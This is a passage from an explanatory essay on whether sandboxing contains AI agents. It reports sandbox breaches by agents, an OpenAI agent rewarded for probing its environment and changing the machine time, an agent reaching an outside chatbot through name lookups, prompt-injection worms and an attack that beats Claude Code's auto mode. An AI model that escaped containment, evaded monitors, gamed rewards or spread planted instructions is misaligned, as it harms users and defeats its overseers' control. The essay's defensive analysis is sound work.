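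However, Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks an open model from 2025 with suitable attack software could have escaped in much the same way as in the Hugging Face breach. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. On this view, the breach is evidence against poor isolation, not isolation in general. This explanation fits the shared credential and the package service. It is less persuasive for Zero Energy, where two newer models defeated a network that an older model failed against every time.

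### Useful agents need connections

Even if every layer of isolation worked, the agent would still have the connections it needs for its work. The shop's assistant has to be able to request refunds, so a planted review could lead to a $39 payment without anyone crossing a boundary. A sandbox controls only what an agent can reach, which CoSAI distinguishes from what the agent may do once it gets there. Restricting those actions requires limits on the agent's authority, such as a permission for one refund on one order.

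The permitted zone is also growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. It believed that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but that each failure could do more damage. Owners who can't limit the damage enough can always choose not to release a model, as Anthropic did in April when it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high.

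*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) is about connections between agents. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, begins with OpenAI's agents, which ran in separate sandboxes but still left one another instructions in a shared package cache, changing what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks the reader to replace the cache with email, chat and shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal assistants. The result, he writes, has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Here it would be text that leads each assistant to send it on.

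One reply to Green is that OpenAI's sandboxes were not really separate, because a separate cache for each run would have closed the channel. This reply holds for training and test environments, where agents on separate tasks don't need to talk to one another. It doesn't help much with personal assistants, because people want them to read and send messages, and owners can't close that channel without losing the function they want.

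The earlier estimate of how far a compromise spreads makes Green's point more exact. If isolation were perfect, a compromise could spread only through messages. Suppose each assistant writes to 200 others and each recipient obeys the planted text with probability p. Each compromised assistant would then compromise 200p others on average, so the text can keep spreading if p is above 0.5%. At the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, that average would be 0.2 and the worm would die out. But an attacker would first look for wording that works better than average, and many people would be using weaker models.

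Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers found that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but that no such worm has yet appeared in the wild. The threat is therefore plausible but unproven. In this example, whether the worm spreads depends on how well the models resist the injections, which sandboxing does not change.

### What defences in the model can add

Model-level defences include training, instructions and other models that review an agent's actions. Anthropic recommends containing the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second, because model-level defences always miss something. Persistent attackers still sometimes get an injection past Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions. In two of the incidents that taught Anthropic most, data left through a permitted route, and nothing looked unusual enough for a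 model-level defence to catch.

A check that misses 17% of attacks can add more protection than another boundary that fails once in 100, if it fails for different reasons. For example, an intruder gets past two such boundaries once in 1,700 attacks if 5% of their failures are shared. Adding a third boundary with the same common cause improves this to once in 2,000. Adding the check instead improves it to about once in 10,000, if its misses are unrelated to the boundaries' failures.

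The 17%, however, comes from agents that went too far on their own, not from attackers. According to Willison, the prompt injection researcher Johann Rehberger reports an attack on auto mode that works about 80% of the time. It gets Claude Code to run a malicious file without detecting that it is doing so. Against that attack, the same calculation gives once in about 2,100, hardly better than the third boundary. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger concludes that unattended agents need a sandbox and restricted network access.

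OpenAI takes a broader view than Anthropic's order of priority. It wants several independent controls for each of prevention, detection and limiting the damage, along with monitoring, and training that makes models less inclined to attack. Part of its evidence comes from a test it created after the breach to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product, which the technical report names as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

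A hundredfold reduction in how often models try to attack the infrastructure is large, but it still leaves some attempts. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack, six still would, and one may be enough if it can share what it finds. Tests run without these safeguards, as OpenAI's were, also have to rely much more on isolation than ordinary products do.

The strongest reason to work on the model as well is OpenAI's account of how its research model learned to look for ways out. Some training tasks were impossible with the tools provided, but agents that explored their surroundings sometimes succeeded anyway. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to do this. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of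 the training runs that produced the model. The model had also trained during the period when the package service offered a message board and a route to the internet.

Isolation and the model's behaviour are therefore not independent layers. If the sandbox has a gap during training, the model can be rewarded for finding gaps, which makes every later sandbox more likely to fail. Better isolation would have prevented some of that learning, and the remaining gaps would have been less dangerous if the rewards had been better designed.

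OpenAI's later experience also supports the combination. Green reports that in late September 2026 the company paused further reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest internal model after an agent used name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The network restrictions that OpenAI had tightened since July still had a gap, but this time the discovery led the company to pause training.

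### What more layers cost

Strengthening isolation can delay work. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the breach to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Isolation can also block work, such as the uploads that Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox prevented.

Isolation also hides activity from security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches each computer for signs of an intrusion. When they asked why the software couldn't see what Cowork was doing, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine confining Claude also blocks the software from looking inside. From the outside, the virtual machine looks like a single program. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the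 same as live monitoring.

This drawback reduces the benefit of the other layers, since an undetected intruder has time to try to break through them one by one. An owner could put a sensor inside the virtual machine, but an intruder with full control of the machine might switch it off. A sensor at the boundary is safer from tampering, though it detects only what crosses the boundary. Anthropic sends tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can inspect a tool's result before the model reads it. It accepts the extra delay because, once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.
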